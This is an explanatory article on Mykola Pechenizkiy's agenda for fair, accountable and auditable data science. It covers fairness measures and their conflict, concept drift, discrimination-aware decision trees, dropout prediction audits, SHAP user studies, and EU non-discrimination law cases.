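# Mykola Pechenizkiy's agenda for responsible and trustworthy data science

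## Pechenizkiy's work and what the agenda joins together

Mykola Pechenizkiy is a Ukrainian-born computer scientist who holds the chair of data mining at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands and directs its Center for Safe AI. Data mining is the search for patterns in large collections of records, usually to predict something about new cases, such as which borrowers will repay a loan. Since about 2009, he and his colleagues have worked on how predictive models may treat groups of people unequally, and how models that worked well at first may become wrong as the world changes. In talks, papers and an interview, he treats both issues, along with explaining models and having outsiders check them, as parts of one problem.

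He has never set the programme out in a single document. A reader has to piece it together from biographies, abstracts, the interview and technical papers, most of them co-written. He did the early work on discrimination with Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, and Hilde Weerts is first author of the main later papers on fairness.

### From responsible data science to safe AI

In 2019 Pechenizkiy led Responsible Data Science, an interdisciplinary programme at the university's Data Science Center. ICICIS's *Mykola Pechenizkiy*, a speaker biography from an Egyptian computing conference, describes the programme's aim as techniques for "informed, accountable and transparent analytics". Responsible data science here means data analysis designed to be fair, transparent and accountable as well as accurate, and his talks that year applied the idea to education. By 2023 he usually used the label trustworthy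 AI, an umbrella term for AI that is robust, reliable, safe, secure and understandable. TU/e was already using the word "trustworthy" for a university-wide effort in 2021, so he may have adopted the new label as much because the university used it as because his research had changed.

The Center for Safe AI is the latest stage. Pechenizkiy is its founding director, according to the biography published with his abstract for a talk on evaluating AI (Pechenizkiy, 2026). On his home page, he lists this post before his chair and before an adjunct professorship at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland.

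The most detailed public description of the center is an undated job advertisement, Eindhoven University of Technology's *Assistant Professors in Safe AI*. It lists five themes:

- AI value alignment: bringing AI into line with moral values and ethical standards, among them fairness, accountability, justice and transparency.
- AI compliance: making possible meaningful audits and certification of AI systems against law, regulation and policy.
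- AI robustness: keeping systems resilient in a wide range of conditions, including unexpected situations and adversarial use.
- AI frugality: economy in computation, data and other resources.
- AI-human collaboration: support for cooperative work between people and AI systems.

The first three continue the 2019 programme under new names. "Value alignment" here is closer to fairness research than to the concern, common elsewhere in AI safety, that systems will pursue goals their makers never intended. Frugality and human collaboration have no counterpart in the 2019 description. In the longer text, reposted on the job site IamExpat as *Assistant Professors in Safe AI*, the center also wants models that are interpretable, fair, compliant with law and ethics, robust against attacks and noisy data, and "free from decay". The last phrase relates to Pechenizkiy's older specialty, data that change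 over time. The advertisement is evidence only of the center's ambitions, and several of these properties are in tension with one another.

### The 2021 interview

Pechenizkiy gave his fullest plain-language account of the agenda in an interview of 16 March 2021, Eindhoven University of Technology's *Why ethics should be integral part of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The interviewer opens with the false accusations of childcare benefit fraud over which the Dutch government had resigned two months earlier. Pechenizkiy argues that ethics should be part of the design of an AI system and can no longer be an afterthought to an optimization problem. An algorithm that helps employers decide whom to interview should be accurate, but also respect diversity and comply with the law. A system that diagnoses skin cancer should work for women as well as men, and for dark skin as well as light.

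His slogan for this is "We should stop blaming the data and make AI trustworthy by design". In the same interview, he says that predictions necessarily reflect the data behind them and that those data often carry existing inequalities. This is slightly at odds with the slogan, but the two are consistent if the slogan is about responsibility. He grants that data are always biased in some way. Engineers know this in advance, so even if a skewed dataset explains a bad outcome, it hardly excuses the people who built on it.

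He asks those people for models that are explainable and certifiable, but he does not define "certifiable". Eindhoven University of Technology says on its Data and AI cluster's website that his group studies how to audit AI systems, or have them audit themselves, for compliance with regulations and with guidelines on privacy, fairness and non-discrimination. An audit checks a model, its data and its results for errors, unfair bias or breaches of law. "Certifiable" presumably means that a model could pass such an audit.

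Pechenizkiy is more cautious than his slogan implies, and points out that an engineer needs access to sensitive information to learn an unbiased model. Deleting the age column, the obvious way to stop a model from discriminating by age, seldom works. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) explains why. In a German dataset of loan applicants, credit ratings correlate with age. Removing the ages doesn't remove the discrimination, because other columns, such as home ownership, predict age quite well. It also makes the discrimination impossible to measure, let alone correct.

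He says that different notions of fairness also conflict, and that balancing them involves philosophy and law as well as the exact sciences. He sees a wide divide between the disciplines that would have to work together on this. Computer scientists oversimplify real problems to optimize them, while social scientists often lack a clear view of what a system can implement. He hopes for a common vocabulary and expects it to take commitment and extra funding.

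Pechenizkiy thinks nobody should build some systems. Using face or speech recognition to predict sex or sexual orientation would be plainly unethical, and predicting IQ from facial features would be both unethical and unscientific. Equal error rates across groups would not make either acceptable. "Trustworthy by design" therefore presupposes a decision about whether to design the system at all, and Pechenizkiy does not say who should make it.

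His last reservation is about his own field. He welcomes the ethical impact statements that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required in 2020, but he warns of hype in AI ethics like the hype in AI. He says that "if you don't have AI, you don't have ethics in AI" and that much of computer science probably has no ethical impact.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

The conflict between notions of fairness is partly plain arithmetic, and two common measures are enough to show it. Let Y be the true outcome, with Y = 1 for a borrower who repays, and let Ŷ be the model's prediction. Let S be a sensitive characteristic, a trait such as sex or ethnicity on which unequal treatment raises a fairness concern. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. For groups a and b:

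P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = b)

The formula for demographic parity does not use the true outcome. This is useful when people have reason to distrust the recorded outcomes, but a drawback when the groups really do differ in the respect that matters for the decision.

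Now write p for a group's base rate, the share of the group that truly belongs to the class in question, here the share who repay. TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates. The group's rate of positive predictions is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). Under equalized odds both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, so subtracting one group's rate from the other's leaves

gap in positive predictions = (TPR − FPR) × (p_a − p_b)

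The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, and in the latter case the model picks out good borrowers no better than chance. So when base rates differ, no model with any predictive value can satisfy both measures. Suppose 80% of group a and 60% of group b repay, and a bank's model approves 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in each group. The model meets equalized odds exactly, but it approves 76% of group a and 62% of group b, a 14-point breach of demographic parity.

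Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. Which measure the bank should meet depends on why the base rates differ and whether the repayment records are reliable. Pechenizkiy assigns these questions to philosophy and law.

### Models that go out of date

Both measures describe a model at one moment, while much of Pechenizkiy's other work concerns what happens later. Patterns in data evolve, and Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama observe in *An overview of concept drift applications* that models built on them quickly become obsolete. Concept drift is change over time in the data or in the relation being predicted.

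Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, give the formal definition. Pechenizkiy is one of the survey's five authors, and the university's record of *A survey on concept drift adaptation* shows 2,687 citations. With X for the inputs and y for the outcome, drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if

there is some X for which p_t₀(X, y) ≠ p_t₁(X, y)

where p is the joint distribution of inputs and outcome. A joint distribution is the product of two parts, p(X) and p(y | X), and either can move. If only p(X) moves, the model meets a different mix of cases but the relation it learned still holds. Gama and colleagues call this virtual drift, while noting that other researchers have used the term differently. If p(y | X) moves, the relation itself has changed. That is real drift, and it can happen while the inputs look just as they did before.

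Their example is a real estate news filter for a reader who is looking for an apartment. Articles about dwellings are relevant to this reader, and articles about holiday homes are not. When a new editor changes the writing style, the inputs shift, but the reader still wants articles about dwellings. When the reader later buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the same articles keep coming, but their correct labels swap.

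Real drift makes the old model obsolete, and it is harder to notice because the incoming articles don't show that the purchase has happened. Detecting it generally takes feedback. Gama and colleagues describe a loop in which the system makes a prediction, later receives the true outcome, measures its error, and updates the model if necessary. The system must react quickly to a lasting change without mistaking a single odd case for one. They acknowledge that outcomes may arrive late or never. In lending, for example, a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

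Under these definitions, drift can affect a model's fairness. A fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so if the mix of applicants in one group changes, the model can violate demographic parity even though p(y | X) has not changed. If p(y | X) changes but the distribution of applicants' inputs does not, approval rates stay the same and a check of demographic parity detects no change, but the true and false positive rates of the two groups may have diverged. A fairness check at release would miss both changes, which is a good reason for an agenda about fairness to include monitoring.

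### Three places to intervene

Fairness-aware machine learning covers methods that change the training data, the learning process or the outputs so that a model meets a chosen fairness measure. Kamiran and colleagues sort their own early methods into these three types in a 2013 chapter. They define discrimination as the rate of positive labels in the favoured group minus the rate in the disadvantaged group, so a score of zero is demographic parity. Their running example is a bank that wants to send a promotion to people with high incomes. In its records of ten customers, four of the five men and two of the five women have high incomes, so the discrimination is 40 percentage points.

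The bank can repair the data before any learning starts. One method, "massaging", changes labels near the borderline. Among the women labelled "low", the one who looks most like a high earner becomes "high", and among the men labelled "high", the one who looks least like a high earner becomes "low". Each sex then has three high earners. Another method leaves the labels unchanged and weights the records. High-income women make up 20% of the table but would make up 30% if sex and income were independent, so each of them gets a weight of 1.5. Kamiran and Calders tested such preprocessing on real data. Any learning algorithm can use the repaired table, but the repair doesn't guarantee that the resulting model will be free of the gap.

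A designer can instead change how the algorithm learns, typically by adding a fairness constraint, a fairness measure that the algorithm must satisfy while it maximizes predictive performance. The designer can also correct the results after learning. Fairmatch, a 2020 algorithm by Pechenizkiy's doctoral student Masoud Mansoury, takes the output of an existing recommender system and raises the visibility of good items that the system recommended too little.

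### The decision tree of 2010

Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010), in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, changed how a decision tree is learned and also corrected the result. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort cases into endpoints, or leaves, and gives every case in a leaf the same prediction. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm picks the question that is most informative about the class, usually measured by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty that a question brings. The 2010 method computes this gain twice, once for the class and once for the sensitive characteristic. According to *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021), the algorithm then either subtracts the second gain from the first or divides the first by the second. Either way, a question scores well if, for example, it separates high from low incomes without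 separating men from women.

For the ten customers, the 2013 chapter scores possible splits with the Gini index, which measures how mixed the branches are after a split, with 0 meaning that each branch is pure. For income, a split by sex scores 0.4 and a split by ethnicity 0.32, so ethnicity is the better predictor. When the same index is applied to sex, a split by sex scores 0, since it separates men from women completely, and a split by ethnicity scores 0.5, the maximum, since both branches hold men and women in equal numbers. The modified algorithm will therefore split by ethnicity, which predicts income better and reveals nothing about sex. It is meant to prevent discrimination against women, but it sorts the bank's customers into natives and non-natives because it protects only the characteristic that the user names. Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in the chapter,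 warning that removing gender discrimination may introduce discrimination by age.

Relabelling starts from a finished decision tree. In the example, the tree predicts a high income for all natives and for non-natives with a university degree, and a low income for everyone else. Four of the five men and three of the five women get the positive prediction, a gap of 20 percentage points. The algorithm calculates how much discrimination and how much accuracy would be lost by flipping each leaf's label. Flipping the leaf for non-native graduates adds one error among the ten customers, while flipping the leaf for non-natives without a degree adds three. (According to the chapter, each flip removes 10 points of discrimination. A recount gives 20 for each, but the ranking doesn't change.) The algorithm therefore flips the graduates' leaf, which closes the gap.

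That leaf holds one person, a non-native man with a degree and a high income. The tree used to classify him correctly and now classifies him incorrectly, and no woman receives a new offer. The tree nevertheless satisfies demographic parity, because that depends only on the difference between two rates.

In larger trees, the algorithm works down the ranking until discrimination falls below a threshold set by the user. *Fairness-Aware Process Mining* (2019), which reuses the procedure, explains that it relies on a ranking because finding the best possible set of leaves is equivalent to the knapsack problem (packing the most value into a limited space), which is hard to solve exactly at scale.

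In the 2021 interview, Pechenizkiy said that this technique takes discrimination into account "without losing in accuracy" and works better than cleaning the data first. The papers are more modest, and the 2010 abstract reports "only little loss in accuracy". The 2013 chapter gives figures for the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records and is used to predict whether a person's income is above or below 50,000 dollars a year. The share of men above that threshold is 19.45 percentage points higher than the share of women.

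| Method | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree, sex not used for prediction | 16.65% | 86.01% |
| Decision tree trained on repaired data | 3.32% | 84.44% |
| Decision tree with relabelled leaves | 0% | "reasonably high" |

The interview overstates the result. Repairing the data removed four fifths of the discrimination but lowered accuracy by 1.57 percentage points, or 157 more errors in every 10,000 predictions. Many banks would accept that loss. The chapter's text gives no accuracy figure for the relabelled trees, which come closest to the method Pechenizkiy was describing. It contains only a general claim that the techniques involve a "minimal loss".

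Removing discrimination also limits how accurate a model can be. A perfect model of the Adult data would reproduce the 19.45-point gap. Women make up about a third of the records, so closing the gap with the fewest errors means wrongly marking some women as high earners, which misclassifies at least 6.4% of all cases. A model with zero discrimination can therefore be at most about 93.6% accurate on this data. Trees at 84 to 86% are well below that limit, so the limit alone doesn't force them to lose accuracy, but more accurate models have less room to remove discrimination without a loss.

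Accuracy here means agreement with the historical labels, so losing some of it can matter less when those labels are biased. Human judgements can be biased in this way, as when appraisal scores understate the work of one group. Such systematic error in recorded data is called measurement bias. This argument is weaker for the Adult dataset, because its labels record what people earned. The wage gap behind them may be unjust, but a bank using a less accurate model to look for rich customers would still find fewer of them.

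A second result in the chapter bears on "trustworthy by design". Changing how the tree chooses its questions did not, by itself, significantly reduce discrimination. Kamiran and colleagues call this a "surprising failure", and according to *FAHT* (2019), by Zhang and Ntoutsi, the 2010 paper had already acknowledged it. Most of the reduction came from the relabelling. The successful part of the method therefore corrected a model after it had learned to discriminate, rather than building fairness into the learning.

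Later methods have superseded this one. Zhang and Ntoutsi replaced its indirect test with a direct one that scores each split by how much discrimination it removes, and built this into a tree that learns from a continuous stream of data, where drift is expected. The method in *Fair Tree Classifier Using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) handles several sensitive characteristics at once and lets the user choose how much performance to give up for fairness, a trade-off the paper calls "unavoidable".

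## Predicting student dropout: what an audit has to examine

With the decision tree of 2010 and its successors, a prediction is counted as wrong when it disagrees with the historical record. In *Predicting Students Drop Out*, a study from the year before, some of the mistakes turned out to be in the record. Dekker, Pechenizkiy and Vleeshouwers (2009) tried to predict, either before students started or after their first semester, which of them would leave an electrical engineering program. The study later won a Test of Time Award from the Educational Data Mining conference. In his award talk in Montreal, *Facets of Fairness and Transparency in Student Learning Analytics*, Pechenizkiy (2019) returned to the case and asked what an audit of such a model would need to examine. His slides often give only a few words to a point.

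### How good were the predictions?

| Information used | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School records | One rule on the average science grade | 68% |
| School records and first university results | One rule on the linear algebra result | 75% |
| School records and first university results | Small decision tree | 79% |
| School records and first university results | Decision trees and other classifiers | about 80% |

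A diagram in the slides divides the students 40% to 60%, presumably into those who left and those who stayed. If so, predicting that everyone would stay would be right 60% of the time, and using the school science grade adds only eight points. With the school records alone, more features and other techniques brought no significant improvement, but adding a university exam, linear algebra, did. That exam was at the top of every decision tree, and the small tree used only two other facts, a calculus result and the school science average.

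Next to the 80%, Pechenizkiy gives "40-50% FPs" (false positives). He doesn't define the percentage or name the positive class, but arithmetic rules out some meanings. Suppose 40 of 100 students leave and a model makes 20 errors. If "positive" meant leaving, wrongly flagging 40 to 50% of the students who stayed would produce at least 24 errors. Twenty errors are also too few for 40 to 50% of all positive predictions to be wrong, whichever class is positive.

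Two possibilities remain. If "positive" means staying, the model may have missed 16 to 20 of the 40 leavers, with at most four false alarms. Alternatively, false positives may make up 40 to 50% of the errors, in which case the model missed 8 to 12 leavers and wrongly flagged about as many students who stayed. A counselor would want to know which, because if the model raises few false alarms but misses many leavers, the counselor can't rely on it to tell students it didn't flag that they are safe.

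The accuracy figure is the same in both cases. Dekker and colleagues had already recommended cost-sensitive learning, in which the algorithm treats one type of error as more serious than the other. Setiawan, Noersasongko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 studies of dropout and graduation prediction and found that researchers in many of them still reported little about how they had handled classes of unequal size.

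### What the student counselor found

A student counselor then reviewed the study in detail, beginning with whether anyone could act on the predictions. Predictions made before the first semester leave the most time to help but are the least accurate. The linear algebra result is available only after the exam, when students who failed can tell that something is wrong without a model. Pechenizkiy evidently kept thinking about this problem, since TU Eindhoven lists a talk of his from December 2010 with the subtitle "Learning to Effectively Help Those Who Need Help".

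Later evidence supports the counselor's doubt. In *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment at a large Dutch university, where an early warning system gave counselors information about each student's risk. They found that the system identified at-risk students accurately, but that counselling with its help did not reduce dropout. The experiment tested only one system at one university, but it shows that an accurate dropout model does not necessarily reduce dropout.

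The counselor also found that grades and other features had changed meaning from year to year. A model trained on several years of records would treat two grades of six as the same even if they stood for different levels of achievement. This resembles concept drift, except that only the university's way of recording students may have changed, not the students themselves.

Another question was how to classify strong students who leave. A student with excellent results who moves to another programme is a dropout in the department's records, but needs a different conversation from one who is failing. A model that relies on grades will usually predict that the strong student will stay, which is wrong according to the records. Whether this is a defect of the model depends on what the department wanted to predict.

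Finally, the counselor checked the classification errors by hand and found that 25% of the false negatives were actually true negatives. The model had correctly predicted the negative class for these students, but the data had them in the positive class. With 20 errors per 100 students, correcting these records adds three points to the accuracy at most. But checking only the errors can only raise the score. Some records may also be wrong where the model and the data agreed, and correcting those would lower it. The true accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than 80%.

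### Where an auditor can look

Pechenizkiy draws the path from a population of people to a decision about one of them, and marks four places along it where an auditor can find evidence. The criteria he lists are fairness, accuracy, privacy and consistency. He doesn't spell out what to look for at each place, but the dropout case supplies examples:

- The data: grades that changed their meaning, and students with the wrong outcome on record.
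- The learning procedure: how heavily the algorithm counted each type of error, and whether it had to satisfy a fairness constraint.
- The model's logic: the questions in the tree, with linear algebra at the top.
- The outputs: which students got which prediction, and how often it was wrong.

He proposes two checks for bias in the model's outputs. One looks for favouritism in decisions by measuring the gap between men and women, which demographic parity requires to be zero. The other compares error rates to see whether the model is wrong much more often about women than about men.

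A model can pass a check for equal flag rates and fail one for equal error rates. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women will drop out, and the model flags 30 students of each sex. Among the men, 27 flags are correct, which leaves three false alarms and three missed dropouts, an error rate of 6%. Among the women, only 15 are correct, which leaves 15 false alarms and 15 missed dropouts, an error rate of 30%.

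A positive prediction is good news for a loan applicant, but a dropout flag may lead to either extra help or advice to leave. The same gap could therefore favour either sex, depending on what the counselor does next. Pechenizkiy's slides include neither of the two gaps for the Eindhoven students.

Both checks also require the auditor to name the groups in advance, which can miss groups defined by a combination of attributes. Pechenizkiy's example is Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face analysis systems that found the worst results for darker-skinned women, a group defined by both sex and skin colour. He suggests automating the search for such groups with exceptional model mining, using a method that Wouter Duivesteijn and Julia Thaele published in 2014. The program builds subgroup descriptions, such as "female and dark-skinned", from the columns of the data. It measures how well the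 model's scores match the true outcomes in each subgroup and reports those where the match is unusually good or bad. One slide shows the approach applied to dropout data from several countries.

This search addresses a weakness of the 2010 decision tree, which protected only the characteristic that the user named, but it also produces false leads. With 13 yes-or-no features, one or two conditions can describe 338 subgroups. If an auditor tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about 17 would look exceptional by chance even if the model worked equally well for everyone. The search is therefore a good way to find possible problems, which the auditor then has to test on new data. It can only use recorded columns, so it cannot search by a characteristic that the university has deleted.

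### Dividing a prediction among its causes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had taken effect the year before the talk. In the abstract of another 2019 talk, *The cross-roads of algorithmic fairness, accountability and transparency in predictive analytics*, Pechenizkiy writes that the GDPR in particular has helped people accept that predictive models may need audits. He thinks auditors need tools that explain a model's logic and tools that uncover unlawful bias in its performance. Researchers, he adds, must also study whether the explanations are useful.

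The explanation method he discusses in Montreal is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. It starts from the model's average prediction, the base value, and assigns each feature a contribution, so that

predicted probability = base value + sum of the contributions

The contributions are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. Calculating them involves revealing the features one at a time and recording how much each one changes the expected prediction. That change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, so the calculation averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

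Suppose a model gives students an average probability of 0.60 of passing the year. One student has failed linear algebra but had good science grades at school. The expected prediction for this student is 0.30 if only the linear algebra result is known, 0.75 if only the science grades are known, and 0.50 if both are known.

| Order of revealing | Linear algebra | Science grades |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra first | −0.30 | +0.20 |
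| Science grades first | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.275 | +0.175 |

The sum is 0.60 − 0.275 + 0.175 = 0.50, the model's prediction for this student. Thirteen features can be ordered in more than six billion ways, but for models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP finds the exact values without going through every order.

The −0.275 describes the model, so it doesn't mean that passing a resit would raise the student's chances by 27.5 points. The linear algebra result may only be a sign of something else, such as poor preparation or too little time to study. Pechenizkiy lists this gap between prediction and causation among the open questions at the end of his talk.

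### Do explanations help people to spot errors?

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested SHAP on 159 people. Werner van Ipenburg worked at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, and the task resembles fraud work at a bank. A model raises an alert, and a person has to decide whether it is correct. There was reason to expect SHAP to help, because the person could discount the alert if the model relied on something absurd, and look again if it relied on something they had overlooked.

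In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged predictions that someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, using five features from the Adult dataset. They saw ten cases with the model's confidence score, and then the same ten with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.346). An equivalence test also ruled out a difference of five points or more, so the non-significant result was not simply due to a lack of data. Reported mental effort, measured with other cases, was also similar, at 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it on a nine-point scale.

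One weakness of this design is that participants committed to an answer before they saw the explanation. The second experiment avoided this. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, used 13 features to judge whether Portuguese pupils would pass mathematics. They were split into two groups, and each group saw SHAP values for the cases that the other judged without them. The explanations again had no significant effect on accuracy or effort, and the data on time were inconclusive.

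The second result is much weaker evidence than the first. Its 95% confidence interval runs from SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer to SHAP multiplying them by about 2.6. In his slides, Pechenizkiy calls the overall result "inconclusive", which is fair for the second experiment but understates the evidence from the first.

The explanations did change how people reasoned. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw that the model gave it a large contribution. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in five of fourteen cases and conclude that large SHAP values draw attention to facts that people would otherwise ignore. In one of the five cases, however, the contribution was only −0.01, and the share of participants who mentioned the feature still rose from 1 of 28 to 4 of 16. People may be more likely to discuss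 whatever is on the screen.

Participants in the first experiment cited the model's confidence score more than any other evidence except the features themselves. This worried Weerts and colleagues because such scores are often poorly calibrated. Of the cases with a score of 80%, far fewer than 80% may be positive. The participants were students, not fraud analysts, and an expert with hundreds of features to consider might gain more from an explanation. But the experiments give no reason to assume this, and anyone who wants to rely on SHAP in an audit would have to show it.

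### Fairness without transparency

Pechenizkiy ends the Montreal talk by asking whether fairness is possible without transparency, or whether it is "just another KPI", a performance indicator like accuracy. In the dropout case, the answer depends largely on what has to be transparent. An auditor who has the predictions, the outcomes and the students' sex can run both bias checks even if nobody understands the model. Anyone can read the small decision tree, but reading it would not have revealed that some of its apparent errors were correct predictions, which the counselor discovered by looking at individual students.

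Access to the data therefore mattered more here than insight into the model. If outcomes were recorded wrongly more often for women than for men, the gap in error rates could appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the model, and no explanation of its logic would show why. Pechenizkiy also asks whether anyone can certify a model without looking into its training data. This may be possible for demographic parity, which requires only the predictions and the group labels, but for any measure that uses error rates, someone has to check whether the recorded outcomes are true.

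## Three discrimination cases under EU law

With reliable records, an auditor can calculate how differently a model treats men and women, but the calculation doesn't settle whether the difference is unlawful. Developers would like a number to aim for. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) ask whether a fairness measure can establish that a system complies with the law. They warn that a developer who asks what value a measure should have will mostly hear "it depends". Hilde Weerts and the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis contributed equally to the paper, and their co-authors are Fabien Tarissan, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Pechenizkiy.

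### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a rule barring people shorter than 1.70 metres from joining the police as indirect discrimination. The rule didn't mention sex but excluded a large majority of women.

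A defendant cannot justify direct discrimination, except in a few cases laid down in law. But a rule that indirectly disadvantages a protected group is lawful if it is objectively justified, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a less discriminatory way of reaching the same aim exists, the organisation must use it.

Claimants need only present enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination. This evidence can include statistics but doesn't have to. The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant, who has to show that no discrimination occurred.

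At work, the EU's equality directives cover ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but for goods and services they cover only ethnic origin and sex. They would therefore not stop a lender from discriminating by age, the problem that Kamiran and colleagues studied in German loan data, although a member state may have stricter rules. The directives also don't protect people against unequal treatment based on income.

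### Childcare benefits: nationality as a risk factor

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used an algorithm that scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applicants who weren't could get a higher score, which made an official more likely to check their application by hand. The model's designers had made nationality an input, so the bias didn't have to come from skewed data.

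The Dutch Data Protection Authority analysed this as indirect discrimination, although it looks like direct discrimination. Entitlement to the benefit depends on residence as well as nationality. The authority said the administration could have done less harm by asking whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered in a Dutch municipality, or a citizen of another country with a valid residence permit. It concluded that using nationality was discriminatory and violated the GDPR's principle of fairness.

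It remains uncertain which part of non-discrimination law applies. The directives do not list nationality as a protected characteristic. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list, which includes membership of a national minority, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. Weerts and colleagues think the GDPR can provide the necessary link to EU law. A claimant might argue instead that the real ground was ethnic origin. However, in a case about a lender that ran extra identity checks on an EU citizen born outside the EU, the Court refused to treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin.

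Discrimination was even harder to prove because parents who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text. Under the Court's case law, such secrecy can help shift the burden of proof, but only if someone already suspects discrimination and brings a claim. The false accusations went on for about a decade.

### Amazon: proxies for gender

In 2017, Amazon was developing an algorithm to select CVs. It marked applicants down for details that indicated they were women, such as membership of a women's chess team or attendance at a women's college. It had learned from past hiring, when the company had mostly chosen men for technical jobs. The algorithm was not necessarily less accurate for women, so an auditor who compared only error rates might have missed the problem.

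Weerts and colleagues offer two explanations, and both may be true. Recruiters may have underrated women, in which case the hiring records contain measurement bias. Or fewer women may have been suitable candidates because people had discouraged them from technical careers. The records would then accurately reflect an inequality in society.

Amazon says it never used the algorithm, so the legal analysis supposes that an employer in the EU did. The Court treats a criterion that is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic as if it were the characteristic itself. Refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is therefore direct sex discrimination. Attendance at a women's college seems equally hard to separate from sex, but the Court has not been consistent about which proxies qualify.

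*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), which Pechenizkiy did not co-author, proposes a two-part test. The model must contain a criterion inextricably linked to the protected characteristic ("proxy capacity"), and it must apply that criterion to someone's disadvantage ("proxy use"). Both parts are needed because an algorithm could infer skin colour from almost any photograph of a face, but a given system may not do so. Amazon's algorithm arguably meets both parts in the case of the women's college. The test is harder to apply to a model that infers sex from many weak clues, none of which would reveal it alone. The test is a way to find warning signs, and a model that does not meet both parts may still discriminate directly.

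If a court instead treated the case as indirect discrimination, the employer could try to justify the algorithm by its accuracy, and some legal scholars expect this defence to succeed in most cases. Weerts, Xenidis and their co-authors question the defence, partly because measured accuracy can be misleading. If recruiters underrated women, the test data contain the same mistakes as the training data, so a model that repeats those mistakes will look accurate.

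The other reason is concept drift. As jobs and applicants change, an accuracy figure measured at release becomes weaker evidence. Measuring again is difficult because, as in lending, rejected applicants have no recorded outcome. A court should therefore ask when and on whom the employer measured the accuracy.

### Gender Shades and the exam software

In Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited systems that classify people as male or female. The systems did worst on darker-skinned women, mainly because the training data contained too few of them. Training usually minimises the total number of errors, and mistakes about a small group add little to that total.

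Since neither race nor sex was an input, a court might treat the errors as indirect discrimination. Some scholars object that errors so closely tied to skin colour and sex are hard to call indirect. The directives apply if people need the system to access a service and it wrongly turns them away. It is unclear whether they also apply when a service merely works less well for some groups. Weerts and colleagues lean towards thinking they do, and compare this to testing cars only with male crash dummies, which puts women at greater risk of injury.

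EU law is also weak on discrimination that involves a combination of characteristics. In a case about age and sexual orientation, the Court held that there could be no combined discrimination if the claimant couldn't prove discrimination on either ground alone. The automated subgroup search that Pechenizkiy proposed in Montreal might show that a system fails dark-skinned women, but they might still have no legal claim.

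Robin Pocornie, a Dutch student, complained that Proctorio, the software VU Amsterdam used to supervise online exams, often failed to detect her face because of her dark skin. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that her experience, together with research on face recognition, was enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. The university had ten weeks to prove otherwise, according to Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate*. The university argued that the problems were universal, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023).

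Weerts and colleagues wrote before the case was over. On 17 October 2023 the Institute rejected the claim about the software in a non-binding ruling, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023). In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam acknowledges that it had not handled the complaint "with sufficient care" and apologises. This wording is mild, given that the Institute attributed the delay in dealing with the complaint to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). The only discrimination the Institute found was in how people had treated her complaint. Research on unequal error rates can shift the burden of proof, but it can't establish what happened to a particular student during an exam.

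### Why no single threshold will do

The Court has not fixed how large a gap must be to count as a "particular disadvantage", so a case may not be settled even if everyone agrees on the figures. In Seymour-Smith, employees could get compensation for dismissal only after two years in the job. In the workforce, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought these figures did not appear to show a "considerably smaller percentage" of women.

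The judgment doesn't support a rule that a gap of 8.5 points is safe, though a developer might read it that way. The same facts show a small or a large disparity depending on which rate the developer compares. The share of women who met the condition was 89% of the share of men who did. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men failed it, so women were 38% more likely to be excluded.

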